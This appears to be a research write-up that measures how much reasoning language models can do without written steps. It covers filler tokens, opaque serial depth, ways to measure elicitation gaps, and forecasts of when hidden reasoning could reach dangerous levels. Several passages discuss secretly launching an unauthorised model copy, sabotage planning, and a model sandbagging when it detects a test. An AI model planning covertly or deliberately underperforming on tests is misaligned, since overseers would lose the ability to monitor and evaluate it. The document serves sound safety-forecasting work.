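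The researchers trained a small Llama model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on ten million examples. In a second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but a random shift changed every digit, and only the last input token identified the shift. The model therefore couldn't do much of the work while it read the numbers.

| Task | Immediate answer | Filler | Written reasoning |
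|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 12 numbers | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 2SUM-Transform | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The model without filler scored 66%, which is close to guessing, even though it trained for five times as long. Models could learn 3SUM without filler when the lists had only six numbers, which suggests that the longer lists exceeded what four layers could do at the original positions.

Learning to use the dots was difficult. In half of the training examples, the researchers replaced the dots with written sums of the pairs, which showed the model almost exactly what each dot should compute. Without these examples, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71%, the same as with no filler. In eight of nine runs, training on written reasoning in which each step depended on earlier results did not help either. Pfau and colleagues therefore doubted that the language models of 2024 would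 benefit from filler. The later gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 show that some large models have learned to use it without such specialised training.

### Can filler help with sequential reasoning?

The forum post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* argues that filler lets a model enlarge its layers, whereas a chain of thought lets it add layers. Its author therefore takes Pfau and colleagues' results as reassuring evidence against long hidden reasoning.

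The argument is right about depth, but a reply to the post points out that a model may also lack the width to complete each step quickly. Suppose a lookup takes ten layers at one position, but only six when spread across several filler positions. A 60-layer model can then follow ten links instead of six. Filler can also provide positions for methods such as doubling. It stops helping only when every method for the task needs more layers than the network has.

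This may be why filler helped DeepSeek V3 so much with its chains of equations. A gain from filler on a sequential task therefore suggests that the score without filler was some way below the limit set by the model's depth. It is not evidence that the model has exceeded that limit.

### Opaque serial depth

Layers are a crude unit because one layer can involve much more sequential work than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network into simple operations on at most two numbers, such as addition. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path through these operations that does not pass through a readable token. For example, adding 1,024 numbers counts as ten steps because pairwise addition halves the number of terms at each step.

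Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The true depths may be lower, since finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is probably intractable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts more work as a single step and gets 1,954 for the smallest model. Depths are therefore comparable only if researchers count them by the same rules.

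For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and S tokens of text, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A 60-layer model with vectors of length 8,192 and 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of tokens adds only 60, or about 1%, so even a huge amount of filler barely changes the depth.

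Other architectures can change opaque serial depth far more. If a model feeds its internal state back into the first layer 1,000 times without producing readable text, its depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass. Depth also depends on which intermediate outputs count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces text by revising a whole draft in up to 48 rounds. The model's depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the drafts count as readable, and up to roughly 48 times if they don't, though in practice it uses only 12 to 16 rounds.

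Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if their meanings come from training on human-readable material and later training has not turned them into a code for internal states. Under this definition, a model's written reasoning can still become garbled in practice without increasing the model's depth. The advantage is that developers can calculate a model's depth before training it.

By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. If current trends continue, the depth of standard transformers will double only every three to four years. Outsiders can't calculate the depth of models whose design is secret, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before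 it.

Depth is also a poor guide to how well a model uses it. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers without written working, and its depth stayed the same. Some steps contribute almost nothing to reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest share of the depth, about 12,200 steps, comes from repeatedly rescaling small tables of numbers, which involves no learned parameters.

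### How much planning fits beneath the limit?

Sheffield and colleagues argue that some dangerous tasks, such as secretly starting an unauthorised copy of a model, probably require the model to develop a strategy and revise it several times. If each revision depends on the last and takes ten layers, a 60-layer model can make at most six in one pass. For a plan that needs 20 revisions, the model would have to write down some of its reasoning, unless it found a parallel method.

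Short plans are much easier to compare in parallel than long ones. With ten options at each of three stages, there are 1,000 possible plans, and a wide enough network could compare them all at once. With ten stages there are 10 billion, so the model would have to discard bad options along the way, which takes more sequential steps. It might also recall a suitable plan from its training and adapt it with little search.

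Sheffield and colleagues accept that models could do some harmful things without much hidden sequential reasoning. For example, a model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately give a poor answer. That could take only two or three dependent steps, which would fit into 60 layers even if each step took ten.

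## How large are the gaps on a common scale?

A network's depth limits what it can do in one pass, but most no-CoT scores are probably below that limit, and better elicitation raises them. Researchers report these gains in different units, so it is hard to tell which methods help most. Even the order of two results can reverse depending on the unit.

### Units that disagree

In tests by Brauer and colleagues, filler raised Kimi K2's score on systems of equations from 18.4% to 36.4%, and DeepSeek V3's score on one-fact addition from 54% to 72%. Both gains are 18 percentage points, but other units separate them:

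| Unit | Kimi K2, equations | DeepSeek V3, one-fact addition |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 18 | 18 |
| Relative increase in right answers | 98% | 33% |
| Share of the distance to a perfect score | 22% | 39% |

Percentage points don't account for the starting score. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Relative gains make improvements from a low score look large, since going from 1% to 2% is a 100% gain.

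The share of a gap recovered depends on which score the researcher uses as the ceiling. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses the fully fine-tuned model's score. On that scale, recovering 95% of the gap means gaining 57 points on a task where fine-tuning adds 60, but 1.9 points where it adds 2. Other researchers use the score with written reasoning.

Even within one study, the size of the gap can depend on how it is measured. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe that had a 40% relative advantage in ranking answers but raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%.

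### Log-odds

Log-odds make gains from different starting scores easier to compare. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

DeepSeek V3's score on the equations rose from 31.1% to 61.0%. Its log-odds therefore rose from ln(0.311 ÷ 0.689) = −0.795 to ln(0.610 ÷ 0.390) = 0.447, a shift of 1.24. Each increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of being right. Rises from 5% to 10% and from 90% to 95% are equally large on this scale, because each roughly doubles those odds.

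The table lists the gaps that have both a "before" and an "after" score. In Brauer and colleagues' own filler tests, the "before" score already includes the benefit of five solved examples.

| Method | Model | Task | Before | After | What it measures | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | DeepSeek V3 | Equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | No-CoT reasoning | 1.24 |
| Filler | Kimi K2 | Equations (easier set) | 18.4% | 36.4% | No-CoT reasoning | 0.93 |
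| Filler | Gemini 3 Pro | Three-hop questions | 18% | 34% | No-CoT reasoning | 0.85 |
| Filler | DeepSeek V3 | One-fact addition | 54% | 72% | No-CoT reasoning | 0.78 |
| Filler | Kimi K2.5 | Equations | 31% | 46% | No-CoT reasoning | 0.64 |
| Filler | DeepSeek V3 | Letter questions | 61% | 70% | No-CoT reasoning | 0.40 |
| Filler | Kimi K2 | Two-fact addition | 27.3% | 35.6% | No-CoT reasoning | 0.39 |
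| Filler | Kimi K2.5 | Two-fact addition | 39% | 48% | No-CoT reasoning | 0.37 |
| Filler | Kimi K2 | Letter questions | 69% | 75% | No-CoT reasoning | 0.30 |
| Filler | DeepSeek V3 | Two-fact addition | 21.1% | 24.1% | No-CoT reasoning | 0.17 |
| Filler | Qwen 3 480B | Letter questions | 43% | 47% | No-CoT reasoning | 0.16 |
| Repeated prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25th name in a list | 21.3% | 97.3% | No-CoT reasoning (counting along a list) | 4.90 |
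| Gradual removal of written steps | Mistral 7B | School word problems | 38% | 51% | No-CoT reasoning, probably part taught | – |
| Probe picks the answer | Average of three models | Single facts | 21.2% | 23.7% | Knowledge | – |
| Steering one feature | Llama 3.1 8B | School word problems | 24.5% | 73.3% | General ability (the model writes its steps) | – |

The last three rows have no log-odds shift because they do not measure a gap in no-CoT reasoning from a plain prompt. The table leaves out the puzzles in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* because they have no plain-prompt score. It also leaves out the password-locked models because Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately trained the gaps into them.

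The median shift in the eleven filler rows is 0.40, about a third of the largest. The equation result for DeepSeek V3 is much larger than the usual effect of filler.

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so they cannot measure GPT-2 Small's rise from 0% to 99% on nine-digit multiplication. Before calculating log-odds for a multiple-choice test, the tester also has to subtract the marks a model would get by guessing.

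They can also mislead when a test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose a model answers 88% of one half of a test correctly and 12% of the other half. A method that shifts both halves by 1.0 raises these scores to 95% and 27%. The overall score rises from 50% to 61%, which looks like a shift of only 0.45. Two-hop tests are prone to this problem because scores vary so much with the type of bridge entity.

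### From log-odds to task length

For forecasts, it would be more useful to know how much longer a task a model can complete with better elicitation. A log-odds shift can be converted into a factor in task length if we know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

length factor = 2^(log-odds shift ÷ fall in log-odds per doubling of length)

If the log-odds of a correct answer fall by 0.6 each time a problem doubles in length, a model that solves half of the problems of one length would solve 35% of those twice as long and 23% of those four times as long. Filler raises DeepSeek V3's log-odds on the equations by 1.24. At that rate, this offsets 1.24 ÷ 0.6 = 2.07 doublings, which is a factor of 2^2.07, or about 4.2, in length. If the model could solve half of the five-step chains without filler, it could solve half of the 21-step chains with it.

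The 0.6 is only an assumption for illustration. The table shows how much depends on it:

| DeepSeek V3 with filler | Shift | Factor if the fall is 0.3 | Factor if the fall is 0.6 | Factor if the fall is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 1.24 | 18 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| One-fact addition | 0.78 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Two-fact addition | 0.17 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The number of test questions affects the length factor much less than the assumed fall does. Brauer and colleagues asked 800 questions about equations in each condition, which gives the shift a standard error of roughly 0.1 if we treat the conditions as independent. Moving the shift by one standard error changes the factor from 4.2 to 3.7 or 4.7, whereas halving the assumed fall changes it to 18. A tester who wants a length factor would therefore do better to measure the fall on the same type of task and in the same unit of length,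 such as steps or the time a person would need.

The conversion also assumes that the method shifts the log-odds equally at every length, which is unlikely if the method only corrects the format of the answers. Suppose that a plain prompt spoils 40% of the answers a model would otherwise get right, however long the task. Correcting the format might then raise the score from 57% to 95% on short tasks, a shift of 2.66 in log-odds, and from 6% to 10% on long ones, a shift of 0.55. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of length, the short tasks give a factor of 22 and the long ones a factor of 1.9, although the method did the same thing in both cases.

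The assumption also fails near the limit set by the network's depth, where filler stops helping and the shift drops to zero. A factor calculated from short chains would predict success on long chains that the network cannot solve.

The name-list result shows how far the conversion can go wrong. With a fall of 0.6, its shift of 4.90 gives a factor of almost 290. That would mean Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite does as well on a list of more than 14,000 names given twice as on a list of 50 names given once, which isn't credible without tests on longer lists.

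Testers can check the assumption by measuring scores with and without the method at several task lengths and plotting the log-odds against the number of doublings. If the shift is constant, the two lines will be parallel. If they converge as tasks get longer, a factor taken from short tasks is too high for long ones.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Another scale compares a method with the alternative of training a bigger model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a method as follows:

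1. Train a model with an amount of computing power C, apply the method, and measure the score.
2. Estimate how much computing power, C′, a model without the method would need in training to reach the same score.
3. Divide: CEG = C′ ÷ C.

A CEG of 5 means that the method improves the score as much as five times the training compute would. Davidson and colleagues calculated CEGs entirely from published results. Often they could establish only a lower bound, by finding a small model that beat a larger one when only the small model used the method. For example, GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and solved examples in its prompt outperformed the 175-billion-parameter version without examples on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The larger version took 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG of the examples is more than 26. On two other benchmarks, the CEG was only about 2.

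Most of the surveyed methods had a CEG above 5, and some had one above 20. The estimates ranged from 1 (no gain) for giving a model a translation tool to more than 3,900 for training models to follow instructions. The higher estimate measures how well a model follows instructions, which the training optimised, and the same training brought no gain on many other language benchmarks.

Chain-of-thought prompting had a CEG of about 9 on school word problems. Davidson and colleagues think this estimate is too high because the largest model in the comparison had received too little training for its size. They found smaller gains with the models from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

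Epoch AI's more recent *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training compute a model without reasoning training would need to match models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1. It fits a curve to the scores of older models with known training compute and uses it to find this amount. The central estimate is about 10 times as much compute, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to the training and to the longer reasoning when answering, and calls the estimates highly uncertain.

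These numbers are a poor guide to no-CoT gaps because most of the methods let a model write out its reasoning, use tools or submit the best of many attempts. Solved examples are the main exception, but the benchmarks in that comparison test general ability rather than reasoning without written steps.

Calculating a CEG for a no-CoT method would require scores from a family of models of different sizes, all tested with the same no-CoT prompt. The result would then depend on how quickly those scores rise with compute. Take the invented gap of 18 points from the two-hop example:

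| Gain from ten times the training compute | CEG of an 18-point gap |
|---|---|
| 18 points | 10 |
| 9 points | 100 |
| 6 points | 1,000 |
| None | Infinite |

The gap is the same in every row, but its CEG grows as extra compute becomes less useful. A high CEG can therefore mean that scaling does little for the task, as Davidson and colleagues warn. This may well be the case for no-CoT tests. When Karmim and colleagues enlarged a model about sixfold, its two-hop accuracy did not change, so any method that helped at all would have had a very large CEG.

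A CEG also applies only to models of about the size tested. Solved examples helped the larger versions of GPT-3 more than the smaller ones, so their CEG must change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats CEG as a function of training compute, and treats a single multiplier as the value of that function at one reference point. Davidson and colleagues point out that when the CEG varies with scale, defining it as how much more compute the plain model needs to match the improved one gives a different number from defining it as how much less compute the improved model needs to match the plain one.

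Log-odds are the safer choice for no-CoT work because they need only two scores from one model. A CEG is useful for judging whether better elicitation could match the effect of moving to the next, larger model.

### Which gaps get published

The tasks behind published gaps are not a random sample. Leviathan and colleagues, for example, found the 76-point gain from repeating the prompt on a test they designed to suit the method. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with a clear intermediate value so that they could read it inside the network. They did not pick the tasks where filler helped most, but their selection still leaves out problems without clear intermediate steps.

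Davidson and colleagues describe two further biases. Researchers may choose benchmarks that make their method look good, and they are more likely to compare it with larger models when the comparison favors it. The highest CEGs may therefore come from tasks where extra compute helps unusually little.

A summary can easily omit failures that researchers reported. For example, filler did not help Qwen 3 480B with addition, but the comparison table above includes only the model's small gain on letter questions. Adding a row for addition would slightly lower the median shift.

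A published gap can exceed the gain on a typical task and still be less than the full gap on the task tested, because a measured gap is only a lower bound.

Researchers could reduce the selection bias by fixing the list of tasks before they test a method, then reporting every result. Epoch AI did something similar when it checked reasoning models on all the benchmarks in its database for which it had suitable pairs of models. About 10% of those benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. But those benchmarks were also a selected set, and most had short, easily checked answers, which is where reasoning models do best.

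### Do gains from several methods add up?

Adding the gains from examples, repetition and filler may overestimate the full gap, because the gains can overlap. In the invented two-hop example, repetition raised the score from 30% to 38%, and solved examples raised it from 30% to 42%. Using both would give 50% if the gains add in percentage points, or 51% if they add in log-odds. But if both methods help only by making the same instruction clearer, the score may stay at 42%.

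The error grows when we convert the gains into task length, because adding log-odds multiplies the length factors. If log-odds fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, repetition multiplies the length by 1.5 and examples multiply it by 1.8. Together they would multiply it by 2.8 if their effects were independent, but only by 1.8 if they fixed the same problem.

Some evidence suggests that methods overlap. In tests by Leviathan and colleagues, repeating the prompt added little once models could reason in writing. Three copies of the prompt worked about as well as two on most tasks, but often substantially better on the name list and on another test designed for the method, in which the model had to find the name between two others.

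AlphaCode, a system that writes computer programs, is a rare case where researchers published the score after each change. Davidson and colleagues list six changes to how the system is trained and how it chooses its programs. The solve rate went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Three changes lowered it slightly, and most of the gain came from the fourth and fifth. Each change might have had a different effect in a different order. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined CEG of several methods is usually much lower than the product of their separate CEGs, but they found too few studies of combinations to test this.

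Methods can also interfere with each other. For example, a list of animals ruined a smaller Qwen model's multiplication even though the model had ten solved examples. Other methods may work only in combination. Filler, for instance, perhaps helps only when the examples also contain it.

The only reliable way to find the combined gain is to test the combination. Three methods make eight possible prompts, including the plain one. A tester can run all eight on one set of questions, then retest the best on another.

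## How much do elicitation gaps widen forecasts of opaque reasoning?

An elicitation gap means models are closer to a dangerous level of opaque reasoning than you would conclude from their test scores. How many months closer depends on how fast the ability grows. The gap also makes the forecast date less certain, to a degree that depends on what else the forecaster doesn't know.

### A simple forecast

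Suppose that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning doubles at regular intervals. The time until it reaches a worrying length is then

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold length ÷ (gap factor × measured length))

The formula has four inputs:

- The measured length is how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before the model fails half the time under a plain no-CoT prompt.
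- The gap factor is how many times longer the task can be with the best elicitation. A factor of 1 means there is no gap.
- The threshold length is the point at which unwritten reasoning would be enough for the harm in question, such as planning an act of sabotage.
- The doubling time is how long it takes new models to double the length.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures task length in a similar way, although its tasks allow written reasoning. METR (2026) gives the probability that a model with horizon h succeeds at a task of length t as

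P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, β is the fall in log-odds each time task length doubles, which is used to convert a gain in score into a gap factor.

The threshold is the hardest input to estimate. Nobody knows how many minutes of human thought a secret plan would require, and human minutes may be a poor unit because a model that remembers a similar plan could skip most of the work. The threshold should therefore be a range, even if the calculation starts from a single value.

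This example assumes a measured length of 1 minute, a threshold of 16 minutes and a doubling time of 12 months. These values only illustrate the calculation.

- With no gap, the time is 12 × log₂(16) = 48 months.
- With a gap factor of 4, it is 12 × log₂(16 ÷ 4) = 24 months.

Each doubling of the gap factor brings the date forward by one doubling time, whatever the threshold. Gains in log-odds can be converted into months in the same way. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling of length, DeepSeek V3's gain from filler on the equations (1.24) corresponds to about 25 months. The median filler gain (0.40) corresponds to about eight months, and the gain on two-fact addition (0.17) to about three. Brauer and colleagues did not time people on these problems, so these figures in months indicate only rough scale.

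The formula also assumes that growth continues up to the threshold. If a task needs more dependent steps than the network's layers allow, the trend will level off before reaching it.

### A shifted date and a wider range

A forecaster who ignores the elicitation gap sets the central date too late and the range around it too narrow. To compare the two errors, suppose the threshold has a standard deviation of two doublings, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between 4 and 64 minutes. At 12 months per doubling, the forecast has a standard deviation of 24 months.

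Now suppose that the gap is uncertain as well, with a standard deviation of one doubling, and that it is independent of the threshold. The two combine as

√(2² + 1²) = 2.24 doublings, or about 27 months

The extra uncertainty adds only three months to the spread. But if the median gap factor is 2, the central date moves forward by 12 months, from 48 to 36. The table separates the effects, assuming that the uncertainties follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) when measured in doublings:

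| Forecast | Central date | Standard deviation | Chance of crossing within 24 months | Chance that models have already crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ignored | 48 months | 24 months | 16% | 2% |
| Wider range only | 48 months | 27 months | 19% | 4% |
| Earlier date only | 36 months | 24 months | 31% | 7% |
| Both | 36 months | 27 months | 33% | 9% |

The chance of crossing within two years doubles, and nearly all of the increase comes from the earlier date.

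The gap widens the forecast even less when the doubling time is also uncertain. If the doubling time has a standard deviation of three months, the gap increases the forecast's spread from about 27.5 months to 29. A gap leaves fewer doublings to go, so an error in the doubling time adds up over fewer of them.

The bell curve is slightly wrong for the gap because it allows a 16% chance of a factor below 1. The true gap factor can't be below 1, since a tester can always choose the plain prompt. Lower values make sense only if the factor also corrects for shortcuts that inflated the measured score. A forecaster can set the threshold too high or too low, but missed elicitation always makes the forecast date too late. Averaging over more models or questions doesn't remove that error.

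### When the gap would dominate

In this example, the gap accounts for one fifth of the variance (1² out of 2² + 1²). If the threshold were uncertain by only half a doubling, the gap would account for four fifths of the variance, and the spread would be about 13 months.

This can happen when a developer sets the threshold. Suppose it decides to stop relying on chains of thought for oversight once models can complete 16-minute tasks without them. The threshold is then known exactly, and the elicitation gap adds a standard deviation of 12 months to a forecast that would otherwise be uncertain only about growth.

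The threshold also doesn't matter when a developer compares two models. Suppose the first has a measured length of 1 minute and a gap factor of 4, and the second has a measured length of 2 minutes and a gap factor of 1. The first can handle 4-minute tasks and the second only 2-minute tasks, so the first is a year ahead, even though it seems a year behind on measured length.

A gap also matters more as the threshold gets closer. If the measured length in the example were 8 minutes, the threshold would be 12 months away, and a gap factor of 2 would remove all 12 months.

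The elicitation gap cancels out when the threshold and the newer model's measured length are both too short by the same factor. Researchers might set the threshold by finding the weakest model that can carry out a hidden sabotage task, then measuring it with the same plain prompt used for the newer model. If its measured length is 16 minutes, its true length is longer by its own gap factor, so correcting only the newer model's length would make the forecast too early.

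### A gap that changes between models

So far the gap factor has been the same for every model. A constant factor makes all the measured lengths too short by the same proportion, which doesn't affect the doubling time. If the factor changes between model generations, the doubling time is wrong too.

Suppose that three models, released a year apart, have measured lengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 minute. The measured doubling time is 12 months in every row below, but the true one depends on the gaps:

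| Gap factors of the three models | True lengths in minutes | True doubling time | Time from the third model to 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 12 months | 48 months |
| 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.25, 1, 4 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | No growth | Never, on this trend |

In the last row, the models' ability has not improved, but each generation shows more of it under a plain prompt. In the row above, the third model has the same gap factor of 4 as in the constant case, but the growing gap has also hidden half of the growth. A forecaster who corrected only the latest model would expect the crossing in 24 months instead of 12.

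The gap could shrink as models grow, since awkward prompts tended to hurt small models most in Hu and Frank's tests. But it could widen if training models to explain first makes them worse at answering immediately. Filler brought no gain in 2023 but large gains in some later models, so scores measured without it may also understate the growth in opaque reasoning.

Better testing can also distort the trend. If a tester uses a good set of solved examples only on the newest model, its score will rise partly because of the prompt. The tester should repeat the new method on the older models, though the gap may still differ between models given the same prompt. METR faced a related problem when it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated many models. The new length estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but the growth trend looked a little different (METR, 2026).

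Forecasters who collect scores from published papers have less control over elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a test configuration unless it states how the researchers elicited the ability. It defines a "publication elicitation gap", which may depend on when a paper appeared, what access its authors had to the model and how they reported their methods. Year-to-year changes in any of these could look like growth or stagnation in the models.

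### Level errors and trend errors in practice

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which used tasks that allow written reasoning, found that the length of tasks models can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. A tenfold error in those lengths would shift the arrival dates by only about two years, which agrees with the formula (7 × log₂ 10 ≈ 23 months). But fitting the trend to the 2024 and 2025 data alone brought the date for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years. On these figures, a plausible change in the trend affects the forecast more than a tenfold elicitation gap does.

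In a later note on that work, one of its main authors stressed that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than the exact value for any model (METR, 2026). According to the note, the margins of error for single models have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors of that size are comparable to the gap factors in the examples above, although they can go in either direction.

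*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, compares four shapes for the trend that fit the past about equally well but give different forecasts. For tasks that would take a person a month, the average predicted date is September 2028 if growth is exponential and November 2027 if it accelerates along a quadratic curve. For tasks that would take 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029, so the gap grows from 10 months to 31.

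The reanalysis also estimates the effect of a large level error. It argues that METR's task lengths for 80% reliability are about ten times too long because they ignore how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A METR researcher disputes this, but the calculation still shows how far such an error would move the forecast dates. The reanalysis puts the shift at no more than about a year. Its date for month-long tasks moves by 11 months on the quadratic curve, but by 20 months on the exponential trend, from February 2029 to October 2030.

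When opaque reasoning is only a few doublings from a dangerous level, error in the measured level can matter more than the shape of the trend, so measuring the elicitation gap is a good use of effort. Testers would do better to check whether the gap is changing if the dangerous level is many doublings away, because the shape of the trend then matters more.

### Forecasts under low and high elicitation

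*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives forecasts for both weak and strong elicitation. Its tasks allow written reasoning, and the prompt instructions for the paper's own tests are to think step by step and "reason out loud". The results therefore can't be used to estimate a gap factor for opaque reasoning, but they show how an elicitation gap affects a real forecast.

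The forecasting method had two steps. It used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then used that rating to predict the model's benchmark score. In a test on 38 existing models and six other benchmarks, the typical error for the leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for predicting scores directly from the release date.

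The low forecast used results from 17 models run in a simple set-up with a few tools. The high forecast added the best results from public leaderboards, where other teams had tuned their prompts and tools or let the model use more computation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in the simple set-up. In the best public set-up, it solved 62.2%.

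The forecasts, which date from early 2025, were as follows. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity challenges.

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Predicted score in January 2026 | Predicted date for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench | High | 66% | December 2026 |

For the software bugs, better elicitation moves the forecast date 22 months earlier. The 95% interval around the high forecast runs from October 2025 to September 2027, so the low forecast's central date falls outside it. A forecast based only on the simple set-up could be almost two years out even if its statistical uncertainty had been estimated perfectly.

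The gap widens in these forecasts, from 1.2 in log-odds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33% against 62.2%) to 1.7 for the predicted scores (54% against 87%). But the leaderboard set-ups vary from model to model, so the high forecast mixes improvements in the models with improvements in elicitation, a weakness that Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge.

The difference for Cybench is only six months. Pimpale and colleagues think this is probably because people have put far less effort into eliciting good scores on it. A small measured gap may therefore reflect the elicitation effort more than the model's ability. The same caution applies to no-CoT tests, which have no large public competition to find the best prompt.

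### Fine-tuning as an early signal

If every current model scores no better than chance on a kind of task, forecasters have no measured length from which to extrapolate a trend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to forecast in this situation. When they fine-tuned models on a task, scores rose above chance in weaker models than with few-shot prompts. With more fine-tuning data, the rise began in even weaker models.

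They measure how capable a model is by its pretraining loss L, the error it makes when predicting ordinary text. A lower loss means a better model. The score on a task is roughly

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at the floor B until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope A. Snell and colleagues' "emergence law" describes how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

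E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The fit for k, α and C uses models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. Setting D to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt then gives the loss at which prompting alone should start to work.

They tested the law on versions of the open OpenLLaMA models saved during training. They fitted it only to the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance, and checked its predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). On all four, the predicted loss at which performance emerges was within 0.1 of the true value, the margin they had set for success.

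They then left out the better versions of the small model to see how early they could predict emergence. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could do so from models trained with about a quarter of the compute the first successful model needed. On the other two benchmarks, they needed models trained with about half. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a factor of four gives 18 months' warning and a factor of two gives nine, or less if training methods improve at the same time.

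The warnings were not fully reliable even in this range. One prediction for GSM8K narrowly failed, although slightly earlier and later ones succeeded. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) scored 0.16%. They predicted that a model of the same type would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test the prediction on.

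### Would this work for no-CoT tasks?

MMLU and CoLA questions can usually be answered with a letter or a label, so the law may already work for some immediate answers. But they don't require long chains of dependent steps, and several of the law's assumptions are doubtful for tasks that do.

One assumption is that models with the same pretraining loss have the same ability, whatever their size. This held for the OpenLLaMA models on the benchmarks tested. But a deeper network can carry out more steps that each depend on the last than a shallower one can, even if both predict text equally well. The content of the training text also matters. Karmim and colleagues' models could combine facts about one group of people but not about another, and a single loss figure could not predict both results.

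Fine-tuning on answers may also fail to move the point of emergence, as Deng and colleagues' results on nine-digit multiplication suggest. If answers-only training fails at every amount of data, there are no points to fit the emergence law to, and the lack of a forecast would not be evidence that the ability is far away.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect later training. If one copy of a base model were trained to explain at length and another to answer at once, the two would have the same pretraining loss but perhaps very different no-CoT scores. Snell and colleagues warn that their law may not transfer to models with a different architecture or kind of training.

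*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with another approach, which forecasts an ability from a precursor that appears earlier in the training run. In its experiments, the precursor appeared after about 84% of the time it took the ability to emerge. But a fixed rule based on such a ratio fails when a change in the training recipe alters how quickly abilities emerge. The paper also says that most abilities of concern have no known precursor.

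The emergence law is therefore most promising where fine-tuning on a few hundred immediate answers already lifts some models above chance. Even there, it predicts when few-shot prompts will begin to work, which is later than when fine-tuning could bring out the ability. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals something the model already has or speeds up a change that further training would have produced. Either way, the abilities that fine-tuning brings out in today's models give some idea of what the next models will do when prompted.

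### Whether to add a safety margin

Since the full gap is unknown, a developer could add a margin for ability that its tests have missed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance. The paper considers this especially worrying for AI systems that act autonomously. When the concern is misuse, testers can at least try to match the effort of the people who might misuse the model, but they have no such benchmark for what a model might work out on its own.

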